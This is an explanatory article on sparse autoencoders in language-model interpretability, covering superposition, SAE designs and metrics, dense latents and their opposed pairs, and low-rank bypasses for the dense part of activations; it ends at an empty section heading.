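# Limits of sparse decomposition in interpretability: which parts of a model's activations it captures, and how to treat the dense remainder

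## What sparse autoencoders assume about activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few items from a long learned list, called the dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, use SAEs mostly on language models. A language model's internal state is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that mean little individually. The dictionary items are often easier to interpret, and a person might label one "French text" and another "words that begin with S". But experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that part of the internal state does not break up into a few items at a time, and that the model's predictions depend heavily on that part.

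### Neurons, the residual stream and superposition

Today's language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. Every layer reads the vector, computes an update and adds the update back in. This running vector is the residual stream, and an activation, in what follows, is the vector that a network computes at one layer for one token. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the residual stream after layer $\ell$ as

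$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here Attn is the attention step, which moves information between tokens, $h'_\ell$ is the stream just after that step, and MLP is a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately. Since each layer only adds to the stream, the vector at any depth equals the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

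Reading a language model one neuron at a time rarely works. Most of its neurons, the single units inside an MLP, are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated things. The approach sometimes works in image networks, where some neurons respond cleanly to curves or dog snouts. The coordinates of a language model's residual stream are even less likely to be interpretable individually, because no operation in the architecture singles them out. An engineer could rotate the whole space, adjust the neighbouring weights to match, and have the same model. If the stream has interpretable parts, they are probably directions, meaning fixed combinations of many coordinates.

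*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed an explanation for polysemantic neurons that became the main motivation for SAEs. Suppose a model represents each feature, a property it detects in the text, by a direction $W_i$, and represents several features at once by the weighted sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$ A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. If feature directions can overlap slightly, a model can therefore store far more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, in which one active feature makes features with overlapping directions look slightly active too. A model can tolerate this interference if features are rarely active together.

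Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, would do much the same. At 80% sparsity, meaning each feature was inactive 80% of the time, the network kept four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon. In this setting, the network used superposition to store rare features, while the common features it kept got their own dimensions. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

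Superposition, the theory that inspired SAEs, remains a hypothesis about large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even where there are enough neurons for every feature, and that dictionary methods can find interpretable items in data without superposition. The success of SAEs is therefore weak evidence for superposition.

### Encoder, decoder and penalty

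If activations are sums of a few directions, finding the directions is a problem that neuroscientists and signal-processing researchers had studied since the 1990s under the name of sparse coding. Their algorithms usually search for the best coefficients separately for each vector, which is too slow for the volume of activations that a language model produces. An SAE replaces the search with a single pass through an encoder. For an activation $x$ with $n$ entries,

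$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The first formula is the encoder. Its output $f(x)$, the code, has $m$ entries, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. The second is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x}$. Each entry of the dictionary is a latent, with an activation value in $f(x)$ and a direction in the matching column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$. The bias vector $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the same for every token. Normally $m$ is several times $n$. For example, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) trained dictionaries of 3,072 to 24,576 latents on GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 entries.

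Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The squared distance is the reconstruction loss. $S$ penalises codes with many active latents, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between reconstruction accuracy and sparsity. Without a sparsity constraint, an SAE with so many latents could nearly copy its input, which would explain nothing. The items in the SAE's dictionary are called latents rather than features because they may not match features that the model itself represents.

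SAE designs differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents. The standard version combines a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, with an L1 penalty on the sum of the latents' values. This penalty also shrinks latents that should stay strong. TopK SAEs keep the $k$ largest latents for each token and zero the rest. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent, zero any value below it, and penalise the number of active latents directly. Matryoshka SAEs, described in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann et al., 2025), organise the dictionary itself by nesting small dictionaries inside larger ones. Each is trained to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents, which produces a hierarchy from coarse to fine.

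### An example in two dimensions

The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues sometimes stored features as triangles, and a triangle is small enough to work by hand. Take three dictionary directions 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

If feature 1 has strength 2 and feature 2 has strength 1, the activation is $x = 2d_1 + d_2 = (1.5,\ 0.87)$.

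Many codes can reconstruct the same activation $x$. The three directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount $t$ to every coefficient leaves $x$ unchanged, and the codes (2, 1, 0), (2.5, 1.5, 0.5) and (3, 2, 1) all reconstruct it perfectly. The L1 penalty favors the code whose coefficients have the smallest sum. Starting from (2, 1, 0), that sum is $3 + 3t$, and $t$ cannot go below zero because the ReLU rules out negative coefficients. The penalty is therefore lowest at (2, 1, 0), which has two active latents and is also the true description.

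A search with enough time would find that code, but a one-pass encoder has more difficulty. Suppose the encoder's weights copy the dictionary directions and it has no biases. When feature 1 is active alone at strength 2, the three dot products are 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU removes the negative ones, and the resulting code (2, 0, 0) is correct. When features 1 and 2 are both active as above, the dot products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The code becomes (1.5, 0, 0) because interference from feature 1 cancels feature 2 completely, and the reconstruction misses a quarter of the activation's squared length. Different weights would fix this pair, but no weights fix every pair, because latent 1 would have to respond with 1 to $d_1$ and with 0 to both $d_2$ and $d_3$, although $d_1 = -(d_2 + d_3)$. Real activations have far more dimensions, so features can interfere much less, but the encoder still works best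 when few features are active at once.

### How researchers score an SAE

L0 is the number of latents active on a token, usually given as an average, and most work keeps it between 20 and 200. A latent's density is the share of tokens on which it is active, so the densities of all latents add up to the average L0. An SAE with 16,384 latents and an average L0 of 80 therefore has a mean density of about 0.5%. Most trained SAEs also have some dense latents, which are active on more than about 10% of tokens, far above that mean.

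Two further measures concern fidelity. Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with that of a baseline that always predicts the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert_2^2}$$

Cross-entropy after substitution measures how the reconstruction affects the model's predictions, rather than how close it is to the original vector. The experimenter replaces $x$ with $\hat{x}$ while the model runs and measures how much worse it predicts the next token, in nats. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark suite for SAEs, converts this to a "loss recovered" score, $(H^* - H_0)/(H_{\mathrm{orig}} - H_0)$, where $H_{\mathrm{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss, $H^*$ is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ is the loss with the activation set to zero. The score can make a reconstruction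 look better than it is. If the normal loss were 2 nats and zeroing raised it to 10, a reconstruction that left the model at 2.4 nats would score 95%, though an increase of 0.4 nats is a large drop in predictive skill for a language model.

The size of an SAE's reconstruction error is evidently a poor guide to how much the error harms the model's predictions. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the Qwen3 models and found that raising L0 from 80 to 160 barely changed explained variance but generally lowered the model's loss when reconstructions replaced the original activations. On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than JumpReLU SAEs at every sparsity level they tried, but harmed the model's predictions less only at the sparsest level.

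Neither kind of measure shows whether the latents mean anything. Karvonen and colleagues note that an SAE with unlimited latents could reconstruct every activation perfectly, using one active latent each, without helping anyone understand the model. Their suite therefore includes tests against labelled concepts, three of which recur in the research on dense activations. The scores from these tests also have reliability problems. Sparse probing picks the few latents, often just one, that best separate texts with a concept from texts without it, and measures how accurately a simple classifier can detect the concept from those latents alone. Targeted probe perturbation zeroes the latents most relevant to one class and checks whether the classifier for that class loses accuracy while the others keep theirs. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on skewed data, such as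 only male professors and female nurses. In that example, it zeroes the latents tied to gender and measures how far accuracy on profession recovers.

### Four assumptions

An SAE can describe an activation faithfully only if several things are true of the model, and it helps to keep them apart.

Sparse autoencoders assume that activations are sums of directions, because their decoders can only add directions together. A feature can still be a complicated function of the text; only the step from features to activations has to be linear. Barez and colleagues judge that the evidence supports linear directions for some concepts and counts against them for others, which makes linearity a useful approximation rather than a law. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the encoder adds another condition, because a ReLU or JumpReLU latent switches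 on for everything on one side of a flat boundary. In the paper's tests on synthetic clusters, both designs failed to isolate a concept that no flat boundary could separate from the rest.

*Few directions are active at once.* Training pushes the SAE to represent each activation with few latents, whether or not the model itself uses few directions. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) found that this pressure can do harm even where features are linear and sparse. When one concept implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S", the SAE can activate one fewer latent by having the latent for the specific concept also represent the general one. The "starts with S" latent then does not activate on "short", and anyone using it as a detector gets an unexplained miss.

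Sparse autoencoders assume that the whole activation can be decomposed sparsely. The reconstruction loss counts error in every direction, so the sparse code has to represent everything in the residual stream except the constant $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$. Deng, Jin and colleagues challenge this assumption in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*. They hypothesise that activations contain a dense component that lies in a few directions and matters to the model's computation, and that no sparse dictionary represents it well.

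*Sparse autoencoders assume that the number of directions needed is about the same at every token.* TopK enforces this by using $k$ latents for every token, and Hindupur and colleagues found that its errors grow large on concepts with more than $k$ dimensions. BatchTopK and JumpReLU let the number vary. In one BatchTopK SAE, it ranged from 1 to more than 80 active latents per token. But *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows that the standard training objectives still treat each token's code as an independent draw from one fixed distribution, regardless of how much text came before. In its experiments, the estimated dimensionality of real activations rose steadily over the course of a text, but stayed nearly flat in artificial data built to have the same statistics at every position.

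Any one of these four assumptions can fail while the other three hold. The activations for the days of the week might lie on a circle, which no single direction describes, even if few concepts are active at a time. A model might need 20 directions early in a text and 150 later, though both numbers are small relative to a dictionary of 65,000. Or thirty directions might be active on every token while thousands of others are active only on some. The activation would still be an exact sum of directions, and a sparse code would suit all of it except those thirty.

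## Latents that fire on a large share of tokens

Directions that are active on every token appear in trained SAEs as dense latents, some of which fire on as many as half of all tokens. Interpretability researchers at first mostly took these latents for noise or failed training, because the texts they fire on seem to have little in common. Work from 2025 found signals behind many of them. It also suggests that some of their more unusual behavior comes from how a sparse code has to represent a signal that is always present.

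### What a permanent signal costs

A sparse code can describe each token with only a few active latents because most latents don't apply to it. A latent for French text, for example, is active only when the text is French. But the distance from the start of the sentence has a value at every token, so a code that records it needs an active latent for it at every token.

Suppose a model stores a quantity along a unit vector $u$, with a value $a$ that ranges from −3 to +3. Latent activations can't be negative, so a latent with direction $u$ can represent only the positive values, and the SAE needs a second latent with direction $-u$ for the negative ones. When $a$ is 1.8, the two latents have values (1.8, 0), and when $a$ is −1.2, they have values (0, 1.2). The quantity therefore uses two dictionary entries but only one active latent per token. Each latent fires on about half of the tokens,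 so its density of 50% understates how common the signal is.

Suppose the model has 24 such directions, and a TopK SAE with 16,384 latents and 32 slots per token decomposes its activations. The 48 latents for these directions, two per direction, make up 0.3% of the dictionary but fill 24 of the 32 slots on every token. That leaves eight slots for everything particular to the token, such as the word itself, its grammar and the topic. A linear map of rank 24 could carry the same 24 numbers without using any slots. Deng and colleagues suspect that their dense component is a major source of dense latents, and they add a low-rank linear map beside an SAE as a bypass.

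It is hard to keep an SAE from learning such directions, because learning them lowers the reconstruction loss. If $u$ is perpendicular to the other active directions, leaving out its coefficient $a$ adds $a^2$ to the squared error. If $a$ has a mean square of 4, this adds an average of 4 per token. Leaving out a latent that fires at strength 10 on 0.5% of tokens adds only $10^2 \times 0.005 = 0.5$ per token. Training therefore favours the dense direction, even if a human reader would find the sparse latent more informative.

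TopK can still drop the dense direction on a token where its value is near zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, saw signs of this in GPT-2 Small. The two densest latents at layer 8 were the same in every SAE they examined by hand. One fired on about 40% of tokens and grew stronger later in the text, while the other fired on about 35% and grew stronger towards the beginning. Both seemed to be cut off at low values, probably because TopK kept stronger latents instead.

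### Opposed pairs

Among the ten densest latents, Gao and colleagues often found two whose decoder directions were almost exactly opposite. They guessed that this was an optimisation failure, in which one latent cancels spurious activations of the other. But one latent can cancel another only if both fire on the same token, and a 2025 workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that most dense latents have an opposite partner with which they never fire together. This fits the example above, where one latent represents the positive half of a signal and the other represents the negative half.

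The most detailed study of dense latents is by Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They gave every latent $i$ an antipodality score:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\ \cos\!\big(w_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(i)}, w_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(j)}\big)\cdot \cos\!\big(w_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(i)}, w_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(j)}\big)$$

Here $w_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and $w_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are a latent's encoder and decoder weights, and cos is cosine similarity, which is −1 for opposite directions and 1 for identical ones. The score is near 1 when another latent both reads from and writes to the opposite direction. Two near-duplicate latents would also score close to 1, because both of their similarities would be close to 1. Sun and colleagues checked for this and found that scores approached 1 only where both similarities were close to −1. High scores correlated with high density in TopK SAEs on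 GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, and in JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for the Gemma 2 models.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives these pairs of opposite latents mathematically as the optimal solution, so there is little need to explain them as a training failure. The derivation assumes that the data is one number per token and that the SAE has non-negative latents, a bias and a very small L1 penalty. The penalty is proportional to the total distance between the values and the bias, which is smallest when the bias is the median. The best solution therefore sets the bias to the median and uses one latent for the values above it and an opposite latent for those below. Extra latents do not help, even if some values form an outlying cluster.

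The same argument gives a threshold at half of the tokens. If the number is at its minimum on more than half of them, the median equals that minimum, so no values lie below the median and one latent is enough. If the number is above its minimum more than half the time, the SAE needs a pair of latents, and neither fires on more than half of the tokens. This matches the 50% ceiling on density that Sun and colleagues observed. However, Dorrell treats an idealised problem with perfect optimisation, and most of the observed pairs come from TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, which do not use an L1 penalty.

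If non-negativity causes the pairing, SAEs with signed latents should not need pairs. Dorrell reports that the pairs disappear with an activation function that keeps the latents of largest absolute value, whatever their sign. *AbsTopK* (2025) proposes such an SAE and gives a case study in which a single latent represents two contrasting concepts, one for each sign. Such contrasts may be uncommon. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), judges compared what the two sides of each pair or signed latent respond to. They found unrelated content in 63% of 30 nearly opposite pairs from a conventional SAE, 59% of 30 signed AbsTopK latents, and 65% of random pairings. The study chose its pairs by direction, not density, so they may not resemble dense pairs, but the result is still a reason not to read every opposed pair as a concept and its opposite.

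### Retraining without the dense directions

Opposed pairs of latents show how an SAE represents a dense signal, but the signal might itself be a by-product of SAE training. Training might produce a few latents that fire often to correct general reconstruction errors, whatever the data. If so, removing those latents' directions from the activations and training a new SAE should produce more latents of this kind.

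Sun and colleagues tested this at layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. They trained a TopK SAE on a billion tokens of web text and collected the latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens. They then removed the component of every activation that lay in the span of those latents, and trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they removed the span of an equal number of non-dense latents and trained another SAE. Almost no dense latents appeared in the SAE trained without the dense subspace, while the control SAE still learned them. In each run, the number of dense latents leveled off within about the first 100,000 training steps, so drift late in training does not explain them either.

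The result is strong evidence that dense latents depend on particular directions in the activations. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that loss terms which penalise frequent firing suppress something real. The result is weaker evidence that each of those directions is a dense feature of the model. If many sparse features shared a few directions, one dense latent could summarise them, and removing the subspace would remove those features too. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of this kind, and they know of no reliable way to tell them apart from true dense features. The control also matched the number of latents but not the amount of variance removed.

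### Six classes of dense latent

To find out what the signals are, Sun and colleagues examined Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 latents at every layer of Gemma 2 2B. They sorted the dense latents into six classes with automated tests.

| Class | What its latents follow | Cutoff for membership |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation above 0.4 in size |
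| Context-binding | An idea that recurs in the current text | Steering succeeds in over 75% of trials |
| Nullspace | Directions with almost no direct effect on the output | Over 0.2 of the encoder weight in the 10 weakest output directions |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90% of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, share an initial |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | AUC above 0.75 |
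| PCA | The direction of greatest variance | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

The cutoffs are illustrative. A few latents passed two tests, and Sun and colleagues assigned each to the class whose test they trusted more.

**Position latents** occur mostly in early layers. At layer 5, one latent is active at the beginnings of sentences, another tracks paragraphs, and a third tracks position in the whole text. The paragraph latent behaves the same way when extra newlines are added for formatting, so it does not just detect newlines. The densest latents that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small also track position, so this class is not specific to Gemma.

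**Context-binding latents** appear in the middle layers and fire on long unbroken stretches of text. Their meaning seems to change from one text to another. One latent at layer 13 fires on passages about children's mental health in one document and on a restaurant chain's promotions in another. Its partner, which points in the opposite direction, fires on mentions of a podcast in the first document and on financial measures in the second. A language model given examples of one such latent produced specific descriptions when the examples came from a single text, such as references to a particular series of novels, but vague ones when they came from different texts, such as lists of related items. Sun and colleagues propose that the model uses these directions like variables in a program, binding them to whichever ideas matter in the current text.

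Sun and colleagues tested this proposal with a steering experiment. They gave Gemma at least 400 tokens of a document and noted the phrases on which each latent of a pair had fired. Gemma then continued the text, and a second language model judged whether the continuation resembled the phrases of one latent, those of the other, or neither clearly. They repeated the generation after removing the pair's subspace from the activation at the last token and adding one latent's direction at twice the strength it had shown earlier in the text. If the pair encoded only a fixed abstract property, this change would not be expected to return the continuation to the specific topics of that document. For the layer 13 pair, 81.5% of the flips were correct, meaning that the continuation moved to the topic of the steered latent. For a pair at layer 12, the figure was 76.5%. Sun and colleagues still find it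 hard to rule out an abstract feature that people cannot interpret. The two percentages also come from example pairs that passed the test and are not averages over all the candidates.

**Nullspace latents** read from directions in the residual stream that barely affect the logits, the model's scores for possible next tokens. The model computes logits by multiplying the final residual stream by a matrix called the unembedding. In a residual stream with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction would have well under a tenth of its length in the ten directions that affect the logits least, so the cutoff of 0.2 picks out an unusual group.

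Such directions can still affect predictions through RMSNorm, which divides the residual stream by its overall size just before the unembedding. Writing more into one of them makes the stream larger, so the division shrinks everything else. Suppose two candidate tokens have logits 4 apart, which gives the likelier one a probability of 98%. If the size of the stream doubles, the gap falls to 2 and the probability to 88%. The same token remains the most likely, but the entropy of the prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, rises from 0.09 to 0.37 nats.

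Sun and colleagues tested for this by ablating nullspace latents on about 10,000 tokens of web text and measuring the change in entropy. Ablating some of the latents clearly changed entropy, but the effect largely disappeared when RMSNorm was frozen so that it divided by the same number as before the ablation. Those latents therefore affect entropy mainly through the rescaling rather than by directly changing the logits. Ablating other nullspace latents had a negligible effect. Sun and colleagues speculate that these may track other internal signals, perhaps the one behind attention sinks, which are tokens that receive much of a model's attention regardless of their content.

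**Alphabet latents** promote or suppress large sets of possible next tokens that start with the same letter. The "starts with S" latents in *A is for Absorption* respond to the current token instead. At layer 25, 114 latents passed the test for alphabet latents. Some cover short tokens that begin with "b" or "c", and others cover longer tokens with prefixes such as "br" or "cu". Only 21 of the 114 fire on more than 10% of tokens, but they make up 20% of the layer's dense latents. The layer therefore has about 105 dense latents out of roughly 16,000. Since each fires on more than a tenth of tokens, more than ten are active on an average token.

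**Meaningful-word latents** separate content words (nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) from the rest. The test used 10,000 sentences with part-of-speech labels, about 200,000 tokens, and measured how well a word's category predicts whether a latent fires. Scores are given as AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Single categories such as verbs predicted poorly, but content words as a group reached about 0.8 for many dense latents in early layers. Because both variables are yes-or-no, AUC here is the average of how often the word is a content word when the latent fires and how often it is not one when the latent stays off, so a score of 0.8 leaves much of the firing unexplained.

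**PCA latents** are an opposed pair of dense latents that consistently reconstructs most of the first principal component. An earlier workshop paper, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, had reported that dense latents align with principal directions of variance, but the fuller study supports this only for the first component. Even the top five components together account for little of the length of the other dense latents, so dense latents as a whole do not simply reproduce what PCA would find. Changing the SAE's L0 or dictionary size neither removed the PCA latents nor added many more.

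The six classes together cover less than half of the dense latents, and the PCA latents have a geometric description but no clear meaning. The classification is also based mainly on one model and one SAE design, with a single dictionary size and sparsity setting at each layer. It shows that many dense latents carry identifiable signals, but does not establish whether most do.

### Changes from layer to layer

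Sun and colleagues found that the proportion of dense latents in Gemma 2 2B is stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers. In layers 0 to 4, they found brief jumps in the number of latents that fire on just over 5% or 10% of tokens, mostly latents related to parts of speech. They attribute these jumps to variation in SAE training because none appeared at the 20% or 30% thresholds.

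The directions of dense latents change across layers more than their number does. Sun and colleagues used the median principal angle to compare the subspaces spanned at each layer by latents that fire on more than 20% of tokens. This angle is near 0° when two subspaces largely coincide and near 90° when they share almost nothing. Layers 0 to 4 share one dense subspace, and layers 10 to 22 share a different one. The last few layers depart from both, as alphabet and nullspace latents become common. Sets of 100 random non-dense latents gave angles near 90° for every pair of layers, so the overlap between dense subspaces does not come merely from comparing large sets of latents.

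These shifts limit how far the retraining test generalises. It used layer 25, where the dense latents are closely involved in producing output and differ from those in most of the model's layers.

### A stable subspace with unstable axes

Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting weights, or seeds, will not learn identical dictionaries. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* found that dense latents span a low-dimensional subspace that is stable across seeds, though the individual latents within it vary.

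Sparsity normally helps determine which directions the latents align with, but it does little for signals that are always on. Suppose two perpendicular directions have values 3 and 0 on some token. A code aligned with them needs one active latent, while a code rotated by 45 degrees needs two, at about 2.1 each, so sparsity favours the aligned code. If both values are nearly always far from zero, either code needs two active latents on almost every token, and sparsity no longer favours one over the other. Sun and colleagues therefore warn that dense latents may span the model's true dense features without matching any of them. Their position latents may be an example, since those that track full stops are hard to tell apart from those that track newlines.

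Latents that are not dense can also be unstable across seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of features recurred across seeds in an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that latents that almost never recurred still spanned subspaces that did. Those latents were rare, active on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for the stable latents. A reproducible subspace therefore doesn't prove that a signal is dense. For dense latents, it is safer to study the subspace than any single latent in it, and failing to interpret one latent is weak evidence that the space around it has no meaning.

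Dense features also appear in transcoders, sparse models that imitate what a model's MLP layers compute. In a cross-layer transcoder, one feature can contribute to the outputs of several layers. In a note for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Brian Chen and Joshua Batson examined the ten most frequently active features in a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. They found plausible interpretations for six, many of them concerned with tokenisation or grammar. They were surprised that such broad features existed, since a dictionary of that size has ample room to split them into narrower ones. The note is informal and covers only ten features, so the proportion means little.

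The ten features did not form opposed pairs. The output directions of three early-layer features, for content words, newlines and commas, had cosine similarities of about 0.5. The two most complementary features, one for places where a sentence is unlikely to end and one for places where it might, had a cosine similarity of only −0.14. Chen and Batson see no reason to expect pairs here. Two opposed SAE latents can reconstruct the two halves of one signal, but a transcoder's features describe computations, and computations that respond to complementary situations need not have opposite effects.

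## Splitting activations into a low-rank dense part and a sparse part

Deng and colleagues tested their bypass, a narrow linear path with no sparsity limit, on SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. A 24-dimensional path removed up to 84% of the dense latents, and the SAEs scored better on two benchmark tests. Deng and colleagues use the term "computational scaffold" for the part of the activation that the path absorbs. The engineering result is fairly clear, but its implications for our understanding of the model are harder to judge, because a narrow linear path tends to pick up the directions of greatest variance whatever they represent.

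### The low-rank bypass

The bypass consists of two matrices, $A$ and $B$. For an activation $x$ with $n$ entries, $A$ compresses $x$ to $r$ numbers, where $r$ is much smaller than $n$, and $B$ expands them back to $n$ entries. The output $BAx$ therefore always lies in the same $r$-dimensional subspace. There is no activation function between the matrices, so all $r$ numbers can be nonzero on every token.

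Deng and colleagues let the bypass absorb dense structure before the sparse reconstruction. In symbols, the SAE receives the remainder $x'$, and the two outputs add up to the full reconstruction:

$$x' = x - BAx, \qquad \hat{x} = BAx + W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x') + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

An SAE used alongside a bypass could also take the whole activation $x$ as input, but its encoder would then have to learn to ignore the part of $x$ that the bypass already captures.

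The usual reconstruction loss can train both paths together. Substituting the formulas above gives

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 = \lVert x' - W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x') - b_{\mathrm{dec}}\rVert_2^2$$

The bypass therefore lowers the loss only by leaving a remainder that the dictionary can reconstruct more accurately. The loss does not penalize the bypass's output, so only the rank $r$ limits what the bypass can carry. With $r = n$, it could copy the entire activation and leave nothing for the SAE to reconstruct. In a BatchTopK SAE, the limit on active latents applies only to $f(x')$. In a Matryoshka SAE, the same bypass output can be added to each nested dictionary's reconstruction, so even the smallest dictionary need not use latents for the dense directions.

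The bypass adds few weights. Gemma 2 2B has a residual stream of width 2,304, so each of the bypass's two matrices has 24 × 2,304 = 55,296 entries. Together they have 110,592, as many as 24 ordinary latents have in the encoder and decoder. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 75.5 million weights, so the bypass would add about 0.15%.

### Effect on dense latents and benchmark scores

Deng and colleagues compared BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with and without the rank-24 bypass at matched sparsity. Besides reducing the number of dense latents, the bypass improved sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation for both designs. The Matryoshka SAE was already a strong baseline. When Karvonen and colleagues trained seven SAE designs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a common test bed for such comparisons, the Matryoshka design did best on targeted probe perturbation and nearly best on sparse probing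 in the usual L0 range of 20 to 200.

The drop in dense latents is roughly what one would expect from the construction. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* showed, at a later layer of the same model, that an SAE learns almost no dense latents once their subspace is missing from its input. The small number of dimensions needed, about 1% of the 2,304, is more informative. The 84% figure is the best result among the settings tested.

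The benchmark gains are harder to predict from the design, but comparing SAEs at the same L0 leaves out the low-rank bypass. An SAE with an L0 of 80 and a rank-24 bypass uses 104 numbers to describe each token, while an SAE without the bypass uses 80. A stricter comparison would lower the first SAE's L0 to 56 so that both use 80 numbers per token.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ran that stricter comparison for a bypass of rank one. They were interested in massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. These values can place most of the variance of the residual stream along its first principal component, $v_1$. Delisle and Tan compute $v_1$ in advance instead of learning it. They subtract the mean activation $\mu$, remove the component along $v_1$, train a TopK SAE with 64 active latents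 on the rest, and add the missing parts back:

$$\hat{x} = \mu + b_{\mathrm{dec}} + W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f\big((I - v_1v_1^\top)(x-\mu)\big) + v_1v_1^\top(x-\mu)$$

Reconstruction error outside $v_1$ fell by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models tested. When the SAE used one fewer latent per token to offset the extra coefficient, it kept 99.4% of the gain in Qwen but only 68% to 80% in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. In those three models, a fifth to a third of an already small gain came from having one more number per token. A rank-24 bypass adds 24 such numbers, so reducing the latent count to match matters more there, although the bypass also frees the slots that the SAE's dense latents had filled.

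Adding a rank-one dense part had little effect on probing. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on 20 latents for four text classification tasks, and average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every model, including Gemma 2 2B. Automated explanations of the most important latents became more accurate in GPT-2, the Pythia models and Qwen, but less accurate in Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. If Deng and colleagues' probing gains are real, they probably come from the other 23 dimensions or from differences in setup. Delisle and Tan worked one layer later, with a dictionary of 9,216 latents and only five million training tokens.

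The rank-one bypass had its largest effect on whether SAEs trained from different seeds learn the same latents. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's loss rises when each is zeroed, then counted how many of the top 50 had a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with a latent in an SAE trained from another seed.

| Model | Variance along $v_1$ | Top-50 latents matched, standard SAE | Top-50 latents matched, with bypass |
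|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6.0% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 6.0% | 92.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.7% | 4.0% | 95.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.4% | 13.0% | 83.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.1% | 87.0% | 93.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

The two Gemma models had little room to improve because their first component is less dominant and their top latents already recurred. Deng and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B, so their results don't depend on this problem and don't show how a larger bypass would behave where the problem is severe.

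### One direction, many sparse codes

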